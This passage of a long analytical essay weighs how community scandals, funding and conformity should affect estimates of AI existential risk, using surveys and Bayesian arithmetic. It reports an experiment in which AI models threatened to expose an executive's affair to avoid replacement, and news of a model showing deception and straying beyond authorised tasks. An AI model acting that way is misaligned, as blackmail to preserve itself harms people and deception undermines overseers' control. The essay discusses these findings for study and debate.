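Some people also have a financial reason to play down the danger. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. Employees who own shares in an AI company could also lose a lot of money if governments restricted it. The direction of any financial bias therefore depends on who pays the researcher, and a reader who discounts alarm from grantees has the same reason to discount reassurance from companies.

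The philosopher Alice Crary suggests that donors influence which dangers get attention. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Radical Philosophy), she argues that longtermism attracted rich supporters because it treats threats to the future as problems for technology and philanthropy, and leaves the economic system alone. On this view, AI is a more comfortable cause for a billionaire than climate change. This may help explain the size of the field, but not why Yudkowsky feared AI before there was much money in the subject. Nor does a danger's convenience for donors show that it isn't real.

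### The cost of disagreeing

Several of the women who reported misconduct feared for their careers. If a similar fear keeps people from challenging the AI risk beliefs, we would expect them to give lower estimates of the risk anonymously than under their own names. We would also expect those who doubt the danger to lose jobs, invitations or friends.

Cremer reported about a dozen private messages from effective altruists who were grateful that she had spoken up or ashamed that they had not. One wrote, "I was too cowardly to post on the issue publicly". *Doing EA Better* says that members welcome technical corrections in the community's own language, but that someone who attacks a basic assumption or a prominent person risks a reputation for bad reasoning or the wrong values.

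The EA Forum's voting system can exaggerate how widely members agree. An established user's vote can count up to 16 times as much as a newcomer's, and the site hides comments with very low scores. If 13 people each add one point to a comment and two senior users each subtract nine, the score is −5. A newcomer who sees −5 from 15 votes will probably assume that ten people disliked the comment and five liked it, when 13 of the 15 approved.

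Cremer also gave an example that connects status to AI. In 2019 somebody leaked her a draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism that proposed scoring conference attendees by their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Attendees would have earned points for IQ only above 120. Those who worked on global poverty or climate change would have scored low, and those who worked on AI or for EA organisations would have scored highest. Such a system would have given an ambitious student a reason to find the case for AI risk convincing. The man responsible for the draft told Cremer that the Centre had dropped the idea.

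In the discussion that Griffes started, one member compared the scheme to the databases that most charities keep on their supporters. The comparison is fair for keeping records, but less fair for rating people by the cause they choose. Since there is no evidence that anyone lost an opportunity because of the scores, the draft is better evidence of what some staff valued than of how the Centre treated people.

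Criticizing leaders and institutions seems to have been riskier than doubting the danger from AI. MIRI's estimate of the risk has been far higher than Carlsmith's for years, and both sides argue in public without obvious damage to their careers. Even Cremer was not completely shunned. Her paper with Kemp drew 253 comments, and forum users had given her posts and comments a combined score of about 1,200. This weakens the case for a common cause, because silence about a powerful donor would then have little to do with beliefs about neural networks. However, the evidence has a large gap, because people who decide that the danger is negligible may drift away and so not appear in later surveys of members.

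Belief in an urgent danger can also make people impatient with criticism, because the sooner they expect a catastrophe, the less time they think they have to check whether they are right to expect it. One defender of the movement compared outsiders' demands that it justify itself to stopping Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, to ask him a long list of questions while his enemy prepared for war. But he granted that self-appointed saviours can themselves be the danger, and that scrutiny is sometimes right.

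### Outside experts

Disregard for ordinary expertise contributed to the trouble at Alameda, where some staff could not get basic financial controls adopted. The same attitude would lead AI risk researchers to ignore relevant specialists, or to cite them only when they agree.

*Doing EA Better* accuses the movement of citing experts selectively. It says members point to the authority of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, when he says that AI could threaten humanity, but ignore or attack climate scientists of similar standing who say the same about climate change. The essay also says that disaster researchers moved on decades ago from cataloguing hazards to studying what makes societies vulnerable to them, while existential-risk researchers mostly kept estimating the hazards one at a time.

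Neglect is at least as common as distrust. Krueger once asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer, they said that the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Some academics also made contact harder because they were suspicious of the field. Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their suspicion to the way people feel about someone "who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

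In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described how this separation reproduces itself. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the community's online debates, goes on to a career at an AI company, and keeps up with research on the community's forums. At every step the student meets new people who share the assumptions of the last group. The study is now partly out of date, because it describes a field that FTX's money had just enlarged. It also did not test what members would have believed without the community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn of an intellectual monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes a code under which researchers publish enough for outsiders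 to check their claims.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measures the separation between the two fields through co-authorship of 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two. Ethics researchers, who include many of the rationalists' sharpest critics, collaborated within their own field almost as much as safety researchers did (68.2 per cent of their collaborations against 73.5 per cent). Academics often collaborate mainly within their own field. The study also only partly captures the separation that matters here. Roytburg and Miller chose papers by keyword, so many of the "safety" researchers have no connection with Berkeley, and they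 left out preprints and forums, where much of the argument about catastrophe takes place.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers and found that 97.1 per cent had appeared at ordinary machine-learning and language-technology venues. Nearly three-quarters of the papers were about looking inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended, and catastrophic risk was almost absent. Outside reviewers therefore regularly check the field's measurements, but much less often its reasons for expecting disaster. A reader can reasonably trust a safety researcher's published experiment more than the same person's estimate of the chance of extinction.

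*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that the field has also broadened to include work on technical governance and the safety of whole systems, partly in response to complaints that it excluded people outside the in-group.

### A bubble or an echo chamber

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, distinguishes two ways a group can be closed to outside views. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear relevant outside voices, often by accident, while people in an echo chamber may hear them but have learned to distrust them. A good counterargument can get someone out of a bubble, but people in an echo chamber have already been told that critics are ignorant or malicious, so they take criticism as confirmation of that warning.

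Most of the evidence about the AI safety community fits a bubble, because narrow reading lists, research posted on the community's own forums and friendships between colleagues exclude outside voices without discrediting them. A few habits in EA come closer to an echo chamber. For instance, calling a critic "non-value-aligned" gives listeners a reason to dismiss the critic before considering the argument. But the same community also awards critics prizes and argues with them at great length, which is unusual for an echo chamber. Black Lotus was much closer to one, since Dill taught his followers to suspect any outsider they liked.

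For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, organisers brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events, put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for questions that would settle the matter by 2030, but neither group moved much towards the other. They were closer on the next thousand years, with the concerned group giving a median chance of 40 per cent for some severe harm from AI and the sceptics 30 per cent. If the concerned group had held their views only because they were in a bubble, contact with good sceptics should have moved them more. But the sceptics were just as stubborn, and few people think superforecasters belong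 to an echo chamber. The two groups probably disagreed about how fast the world changes and who has the burden of proof.

Taylor, Pace and Fran all published their accusations on the community's own forums, which is also evidence against closure. A group that systematically shut out bad news would not have let them. But this shows only that members can criticise one another's conduct in public, and they can do that while sharing the same assumptions about AI.

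### Hinton, Bengio and the wider profession

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and neither came from the rationalist or EA communities. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, but changed his mind as language models improved. He also reasoned that thousands of copies of a digital system can share whatever one learns, while people have to teach one another slowly. Bengio became alarmed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He had known the argument for AI risk for years, partly from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, but it hadn't much moved him.

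Their views are therefore independent evidence for one part of the case. Both judged for themselves how quickly the technology was advancing, and few people were better placed to do so. Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky had already done a lot to spread the idea that a capable system might resist human control, but it did not begin with them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines, as they became more efficient, might come to dominate people.

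Bengio's later ties to the network do not explain his worry. LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025, took money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, but he had been warning about AI risk for two years by then. Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate of the existential threat was above 50 per cent, but that he usually gave 10 to 20 per cent to allow for colleagues who were less worried. That is the opposite of the deference critics suspect. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with both men, thinks their fears are badly mistaken, so expertise in building neural networks evidently doesn't settle the question.

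Surveys reach far more researchers but get shallower answers. The best known is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues answered it. Grace and colleagues asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the result as a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. Alexander cited the 2024 round of the survey, in which the answers were somewhat higher.

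Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, is based in Berkeley and has ties to the AI safety community, so a sceptic may suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses this. About 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, but the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. Most usefully, people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. Committed members of the network can't have produced that figure. But people who have barely considered a question may write "5 per cent" when they mean "unlikely", so the exact figure is weak evidence.

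Researchers at University College London asked a different question, "What worries you most about AI?", and let people answer in their own words. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. This is consistent with the 5 per cent median, because someone can think extinction has a one in 20 chance and still worry more about misuse, which is already happening. AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4 per cent, but it is not a neutral judge because the two surveys are rivals.

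The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the most recent figures, from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. The panelists forecast mass death rather than loss of control, and their answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The institute has received large grants from Coefficient Giving, so it is not completely outside the community either.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
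|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 conference authors | Chance of extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Karanam | 3,718 AI researchers | Greatest worry about AI, in their own words | Malicious use 10.6%, alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Chance by 2100 that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | Median 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid, 2% if slow |
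| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same as Grace and colleagues' question | Median answer 40–60%, mean 50.5% |

The Harvard audience shows why polls of people who chose to attend an event need to be read with caution. Their median was about ten times that of the conference authors before the event began, and self-selection could explain the difference without anyone having pressured them. The same caution applies to the leaders who gave a median of 25 per cent. The broader surveys do show that a chance of several per cent is an ordinary opinion among AI researchers. A reader who accepts an estimate like MIRI's, which is not an ordinary opinion among them, is relying much more on the network's arguments.

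### Evidence that needs no trust in the network

Some of the case for concern no longer depends on anyone's estimate. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief said that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and the *Journal* described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The admission went against OpenAI's commercial interest, though outsiders still have to take the company's word for the details of the tests. The episode is good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably get the behaviour they want from their strongest models, but much weaker evidence that such a model would try to take power.

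Published experiments are easier to check. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. Anthropic released the code, so a sceptic can run the test without having to trust the Berkeley community. It is harder to decide what the result means. A paper described in Transformer compares research on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, in which hopeful researchers saw more in the animals' behaviour than was there. It also points out that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the scheming papers. That is a reasonable worry about interpretation, and people outside the group can address it by repeating the experiments.

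The opinions of laboratory staff can reflect both what they have seen at work and what they believed before they arrived. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These employees have seen systems that nobody outside has seen, but some of them, like Coxon, came through the network with their fears already formed. A reader can separate what they observed from what they expect. If an engineer reports that a model escaped a restriction, colleagues or regulators can check the report against logs, but they have no such record for checking the same engineer's belief that AI will probably kill everyone by 2030.

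### Critics who leave the scandals out

Anyone who doubts the forecasts can argue against them directly. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), which a reader reposted on the EA Forum, argues against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They had previously worked at Epoch AI, which Coefficient Giving has funded, but this exposure to the network had clearly not led them to share its conclusions.

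Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI's bad behaviour as a sign of alien motives, but dismiss its good behaviour because companies trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would let one suspect a colleague who brings in biscuits of planning to poison the office. They also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can alter only an organism's genes, which contain nothing that it learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. Training should therefore control a system's motives much more closely. Finally, they expect AI to pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, so that developers can find and fix faults as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes.

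A commenter on the essay answered that some kinds of deception need more ability than today's models have, so not seeing them yet is weak evidence that they won't appear later. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory even harder to test before it matters. The GPT-6.1 Astra episode weakly supports both sides. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, which is how gradual improvement is supposed to work. But the essay also says that successive models have become more controllable, and a more deceptive model is some evidence against that claim.

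Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a different argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They agree that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep growing quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend less on the technology than on people and organisations, which will adapt to it slowly. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics, and on open-ended ones. If they are right, society has more time to notice trouble and to build resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. Their argument is less reassuring about systems that AI companies use internally, because no outside organisation has to adopt those first.

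## How much the scandals should change an estimate of AI risk

Whether Barnett and Kapoor are right about AI, or Carlsmith is, does not depend on FTX. Someone who can work through both sides' arguments has little need to consider the scandals. Most people can follow the arguments only partway, and the scandals matter for the rest, which they take on trust.

### Arguments a reader can check

Rejecting an argument because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who chooses her position on gun control after a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive may be a reason to think less of her, but it is not a reason to think her position is wrong. Similarly, whether training gives neural networks unintended objectives depends on the networks and the training, not on whether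 someone who funded research on the question committed fraud.

The origin of a belief can be evidence about whether it is true. A belief is probably true if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as looking at a cat on a mat in daylight. But coming from an unreliable process doesn't make a belief probably false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable, yet it is right about half the time. An origin makes a belief probably false only if the process is what Klement calls "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. He thinks such processes are rare.

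The scandals would support the conclusion that AI is safe only if the community were anti-reliable, meaning more likely to fear AI if it is harmless than if it is dangerous. The evidence about deference, money and isolation does not come close to showing this. Deference, for example, leads people to copy their leaders' true beliefs as readily as their false ones.

Klement also describes a kind of argument for which the origins of a belief are relevant. In these arguments, someone infers that a belief is true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. One example is "Why would so many people at AI companies be afraid unless there were something to fear?" Anyone may respond with a better explanation of the fear, as Goertzel did when he pointed out that worried people had applied for those jobs. If he is right, this argument for the danger fails, but the others are unaffected.

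The philosopher Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. If someone thinks that Tom's new baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen, the memory is both a cause of the belief and a good reason for it. The remark "You only believe in AI risk because your friends do" gives a cause, but it undermines the belief only if the friends are unreliable sources and the believer has no other grounds. Many people first heard of AI risk from a friend and later read the arguments for themselves.

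Testimony is different because the speaker's word is the evidence. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that doubting a statement made on a person's say-so is a reply to a statement, not to an argument. Similarly, the legal scholar Charles Barzun argues that a legal rule's history is relevant if the reasoning rests on authority. For example, a judge who follows an old ruling out of respect for the court that made it has reason to ask how that court reached it.

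Anyone who reads the business news can check one of Carlsmith's six premises, that companies have strong incentives to build capable AI systems. But most people have to rely on researchers to judge another, about how hard it is to build a system that never seeks power in unintended ways. Some of those researchers belong to the communities that had the scandals.

Even checking an argument requires some trust, if only in oneself. Klement imagines finishing an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and taking comfort in one's good record with proofs. That comfort weakens if someone points out that the work was done in a hurry and under pressure to publish, though the prover can still re-examine every step. A person who worked through the case for AI risk among friends who had already accepted it has a similar reason to check it again.

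### Attacking a witness

In the United States, *Rule 608. A Witness's Character for Truthfulness or Untruthfulness* allows a lawyer to attack a witness's credibility with testimony about the witness's reputation for telling the truth. The rule concerns truthfulness, not general decency, and that distinction helps sort the scandals. Bankman-Fried's crime consisted largely of lies, so there would be little reason to trust his word about anything. The killing of Curtis Lind did far more harm than most lies do, but it is poor evidence about whether anyone reports experiments honestly. A lawyer also has to discredit the witness who is actually testifying, and showing that the witness once took money from a liar would do little to accomplish that.

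Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, describes the simplest personal attack as arguing that a person's argument should not be accepted because they have a bad character. He thinks such attacks are often reasonable, and offers three questions for testing them: how good the evidence for the charge is, whether character is relevant to the discussion, and whether the critic wants to reject the claim outright or only to give the speaker's word less weight.

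Critics of AI risk beliefs most often go wrong when they treat the scandals as a reason to reject those beliefs outright, which ignores whatever other evidence there is. The scandals can support giving some people's word less weight. Walton gives the example of a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child may fairly doubt that the parent is sincere, but pictures of diseased lungs are still just as good a reason not to smoke.

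The parent may also have an explanation, such as having tried to quit and found nicotine too addictive. Evan Hubinger could be challenged in the same way, since he warns of extinction from AI while working at Anthropic, which builds it. He could reply that he works there to make AI safer. Critics may not be satisfied with that answer, but it would explain the apparent inconsistency without implying that he is lying about his estimate.

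### An example in odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much weaker testimony should change an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 5 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 19. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader starts with a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity, which is odds of 1 to 19. The reader has checked some evidence, such as published experiments, and judges it twice as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. The reader judges the community's warnings three times as probable if the danger is real. The odds become 1/19 × 2 × 3, or 6 to 19, which is a chance of 24 per cent. All these numbers are assumptions, used here to show how to combine the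 starting estimate, the checked evidence and the warnings.

| Effect of the scandals on the community's testimony | Ratio for the testimony | Odds | Estimate of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 to 19 | 24% |
| They halve its ratio | 1.5 | 3 to 19 | 13.6% |
| They cancel it | 1 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |

In the last row, the reader ignores the community completely, but the estimate is still 9.5 per cent, almost double the initial 5 per cent, because the experiments have not changed. Discrediting the testimony leaves the reader with the other evidence and, as Marshall saw, does not show that AI is safe. The estimate would fall below 9.5 per cent only if the testimony's likelihood ratio were below 1, which is Klement's anti-reliable case.

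Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the community's warnings add something to the evidence the reader has already checked. If members are alarmed mainly by the same published experiments, the reader counts those experiments twice. The starting figure can cause the same problem. Grace and colleagues' survey gave a median of 5 per cent, but the researchers who answered it had already heard at least some of the arguments, so a reader who starts from that median and then adds those arguments may count some of them twice.

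### How strong the scandals would have to be

Even halving the ratio for the testimony takes quite strong evidence. A ratio of 3 could mean that the community would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if AI were dangerous and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. The scandals give no reason to lower the 90 per cent. If they matter, it is because they suggest that these people would have been alarmed even if AI were not dangerous, which raises the 30 per cent.

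In a simple model, the community is either discerning or indiscriminate. A discerning community has a 90 per cent chance of warning if the danger is real and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. An indiscriminate one has a 90 per cent chance either way. A reader who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the community is indiscriminate should put the chance of a warning at 30 per cent if the danger is not real (0.75 × 10 per cent plus 0.25 × 90 per cent). A warning is then 3 times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. The scandals change the reader's 25 per cent estimate by an amount that depends on how many times more probable they are in an indiscriminate community than in a discerning one.

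| How many times more probable the scandals are in an indiscriminate community | Chance that the community is indiscriminate | Ratio for its testimony | Estimate of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no more probable) | 25% | 3.0 | 24% |
| 1.07 | 26% | 2.9 | 23% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 2.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 40% | 2.1 | 18% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.8 | 16% |
| 5 | 63% | 1.5 | 14% |

So the scandals would have to be five times more probable in an indiscriminate community than in a discerning one to halve the ratio. No finite multiple would cancel the testimony completely, because there would always be some chance that the community is discerning.

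The assumed numbers for FTX gave a figure of 1.07 for a leader who had heard specific warnings about Bankman-Fried. A higher figure is reasonable for the whole record, because complaints about deference and dependence on a few funders come from several episodes and from members themselves. But fraud and coercion also happen in groups with sound beliefs, and the evidence that the same habits sustain the AI risk beliefs is mixed. A figure between 1.1 and 2 seems defensible, which would lower this reader's estimate from 24 per cent to between 18 and 23. A larger reduction would require identifying a habit that links the scandals to the forecasts and explaining why a community with good judgment would so rarely have it.

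Scandals can also raise an estimate of AI risk, because some founders and staff of the leading AI companies came from the same circles and may show the same poor judgement when they deploy AI. Suppose this multiplies the odds of the danger by a further 1.1. With a ratio of 1.5 for the testimony, the odds become 3.3 to 19, and the estimate rises from 13.6 to 14.8 per cent. The effect is small on these numbers, but critics who argue that the people building AI have poor judgement should include it.

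### Fifty people who agree

So far the community's testimony has had a single likelihood ratio, but a reader usually hears from many people, and each additional person who agrees doesn't necessarily add evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If a follower is certain to agree with the guru whether or not a claim is true, the follower's agreement multiplies the odds by 1 and so adds nothing to the guru's own testimony.

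Someone who agrees with the guru 80 per cent of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, also adds no evidence. An extra believer counts only if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. For example, if a researcher would agree with a true claim 90 per cent of the time and with a false one 60 per cent of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5. Goldman points out that such a person can have learned the idea from someone else. It is enough that they listened to the other person's reasons, looked for flaws that person might have missed, and were ready to disagree.

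Most communities are somewhere between a guru's following and a set of strangers. A standard formula, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish's work of 1965, gives the effective number of independent sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *n* is the number of sources and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 when the errors are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. The formula is based on how far the average of several estimates is likely to be from the truth. If each estimate has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent estimates has variance *v*/*n*. If their errors are correlated, the variance is (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Setting this equal to *v*/*m* and solving for *m* gives the number of independent sources that would be equally accurate.

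| Average correlation | 10 sources | 50 sources | 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Nearly all the loss of independent opinions comes with the first modest correlation. For 50 people, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 reduces the effective number of independent opinions by more than 41, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces it by about one and a half. However many people join, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.3 a thousand believers provide little more evidence than ten. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derived such limits for forecasters and other sources whose errors are correlated.

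*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* shows the same pattern in the chance of unanimous error. The paper simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. At a correlation of 0.2 (on a slightly different measure), this happens about once in 2,000 questions, or 10,000 times as often. At a correlation of 0.5, it happens about once in 66 questions, only about 30 times as often as at 0.2.

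How much a scandal should change a reader's estimate therefore depends on what the reader assumed before. Suppose the ratio of 3 came from 50 people with a correlation of 0.3, which is equivalent to about 3.2 independent sources with a ratio of about 1.41 each. If the scandals persuade the reader that the correlation is really 0.6, the number of independent sources falls to about 1.6, the ratio falls to about 1.8, and the estimate drops from 24 to about 16 per cent. Moving from 0.3 to 0.6 would be a large change of mind about the community. A smaller change, from 0.3 to 0.35, leaves about 2.8 sources.

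A reader who had treated all 50 as independent should lower their estimate much more if a scandal alerts them to this mistake. The mistake is serious because fifty ratios of 1.41 multiply to about 31 million, which would make the danger practically certain. But the shared houses, funders and reading lists were public all along, so the reader could have avoided the mistake without any scandal.

### What correlation looks like when someone measures it

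Nobody can measure *r* for beliefs about extinction, because *r* describes errors and the right answer is unknown. Measuring agreement instead wouldn't work, because people can agree simply by both being right, as two good doctors will on most diagnoses.

Tests with known answers show that sources which look varied can share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models from seven families a thousand questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. By the same measure, human annotators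 were equivalent to between about four and six independent judges on this and two similar sets of questions.

Competent sources can still make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies that were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9, and adding five weaker ones raised that to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three strong models was still slightly more accurate than that of the mixed panel, so independence is useful only in sources that are also reasonably competent.

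Hossain and colleagues also found that when a small group of judges shared a blind spot, the average correlation sometimes went down while the majority's decisions got worse. Similarly, the average correlation across the AI safety profession could be fairly low even if the people around Berkeley share most of their errors, so it matters which 50 people a reader has been listening to.

These studies are about language models, and the correlation could be higher or lower among people. People can correct one another's mistakes by arguing, which models that vote separately cannot do. But people also influence one another, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* cites research in which social influence made people's estimates converge without making them more accurate.

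By the formula, at a correlation of 0.3, counting 100 members of the network instead of 50 raises the effective number of sources by less than 0.1. Adding one equally competent person whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it by 1.

### Common errors

The scandals tempt critics and defenders into different mistakes, and most of these are easy to spot.

Critics often treat scandals with one cause as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose each of five scandals looks 1.5 times as probable in an indiscriminate community as in a discerning one. If they are independent, their combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the reader with the 24 per cent estimate should drop to about 12. If all five happened because young people lived and worked in the same few houses, the first is already evidence of that cause and the rest add very little, so the estimate should stay near 21. The usual sign of this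 mistake is a long list with no explanation of how the items are connected. Names that recur across reports, as in TIME's and Bloomberg's investigations, are another sign.

Defenders make the opposite mistake when they explain away each scandal separately. They say, for example, that Bankman-Fried fooled everyone, that Leverage was a separate organisation, and that the Zizians were outcasts. Each excuse may be fairly good, but if five independent excuses each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 33 per cent.

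People who blame a whole community for a splinter group usually confuse the share of the splinter group that came from the community with the share of the community that joined the splinter group. Walton discusses a campaign against Canadian seal hunting in which a New York chef urged restaurants to boycott Canadian snow crab, because most of the seal hunters also fished for crab. Even if they did, it does not follow that most crab fishers hunt seals. Similarly, most of the known Zizians may have come through rationalist circles, but there are about ten of them, which would be one member in a thousand in a community of 10,000. A critic is probably making this mistake if "they" refers to a handful of defendants in one sentence and to everyone worried about AI in the next.

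Some defenders call any question about a source a personal attack. That complaint is fair when someone dismisses a published argument because its author lives in a group house, but not when the author is asking readers to take a claim on trust. If a researcher says that colleagues at a laboratory are privately terrified, readers can fairly ask how long the researcher worked there, who pays them now and what they believed before they arrived. Goertzel's questions about Coxon were of this kind. Readers can usually recognise the mistake because the reply criticises the questioner's rudeness without answering the question.

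The last common error is to examine believers' motives but not their critics'. Money affects conclusions. Goldman cites a medical study which found that 38 per cent of research reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when nonprofit organisations had paid for them, compared with 5 per cent when drug companies had. Grants may affect AI safety research in the same way, and company shares or a reputation built on debunking may affect its critics. The philosopher Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often people can rationally protect their own views by attributing disagreement to other people's biases. The views of the person doing the debunking can be questioned on the same grounds.

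Discounting only one side's testimony can change the estimate by itself. The reader whose checked evidence has a ratio of 2 might also hear from sceptics whose testimony has a ratio of 1/3, exactly as strong as the believers' 3. The two testimonies cancel, and the estimate is 9.5 per cent. If the reader halves the believers' ratio to 1.5 because of their motives but leaves the sceptics' ratio alone, the estimate falls to 5 per cent. If the reader discounts the sceptics equally, from 1/3 to 1/1.5, the estimate returns to 9.5 per cent. The discounts need not be equal, since one side may have worse conflicts of interest, but a critic cannot know that without examining both sides.

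### Laypeople, specialists and policymakers

The more an estimate of AI risk rests on the community's testimony, the more the scandals should change it. A layperson and a specialist might both put the risk at 24 per cent. The layperson uses the ratios given so far, 2 for checked evidence and 3 for the community's word. The specialist, who has read the papers and repeated some of the experiments, gives that evidence a ratio of 5 and the community's word only 1.2, because most of the community's reasons are already counted in the 5. If the scandals cancel the testimony completely, the layperson's estimate falls to 9.5 per cent and the specialist's to about 21.

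Laypeople therefore have the most reason to react, but Goldman lists several ways they can replace the evidence they lose. Someone who cannot follow a technical argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not, though Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor guides because people can train for them. Laypeople can also check for conflicts of interest, which are often easy to look up.

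Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Forecasts of AI's abilities in 2025 can already be checked this way, but nobody wants to wait to see whether a forecast of catastrophe comes true. A layperson can also look to people outside the network, such as the conference authors whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, since the scandals have little relevance to them.

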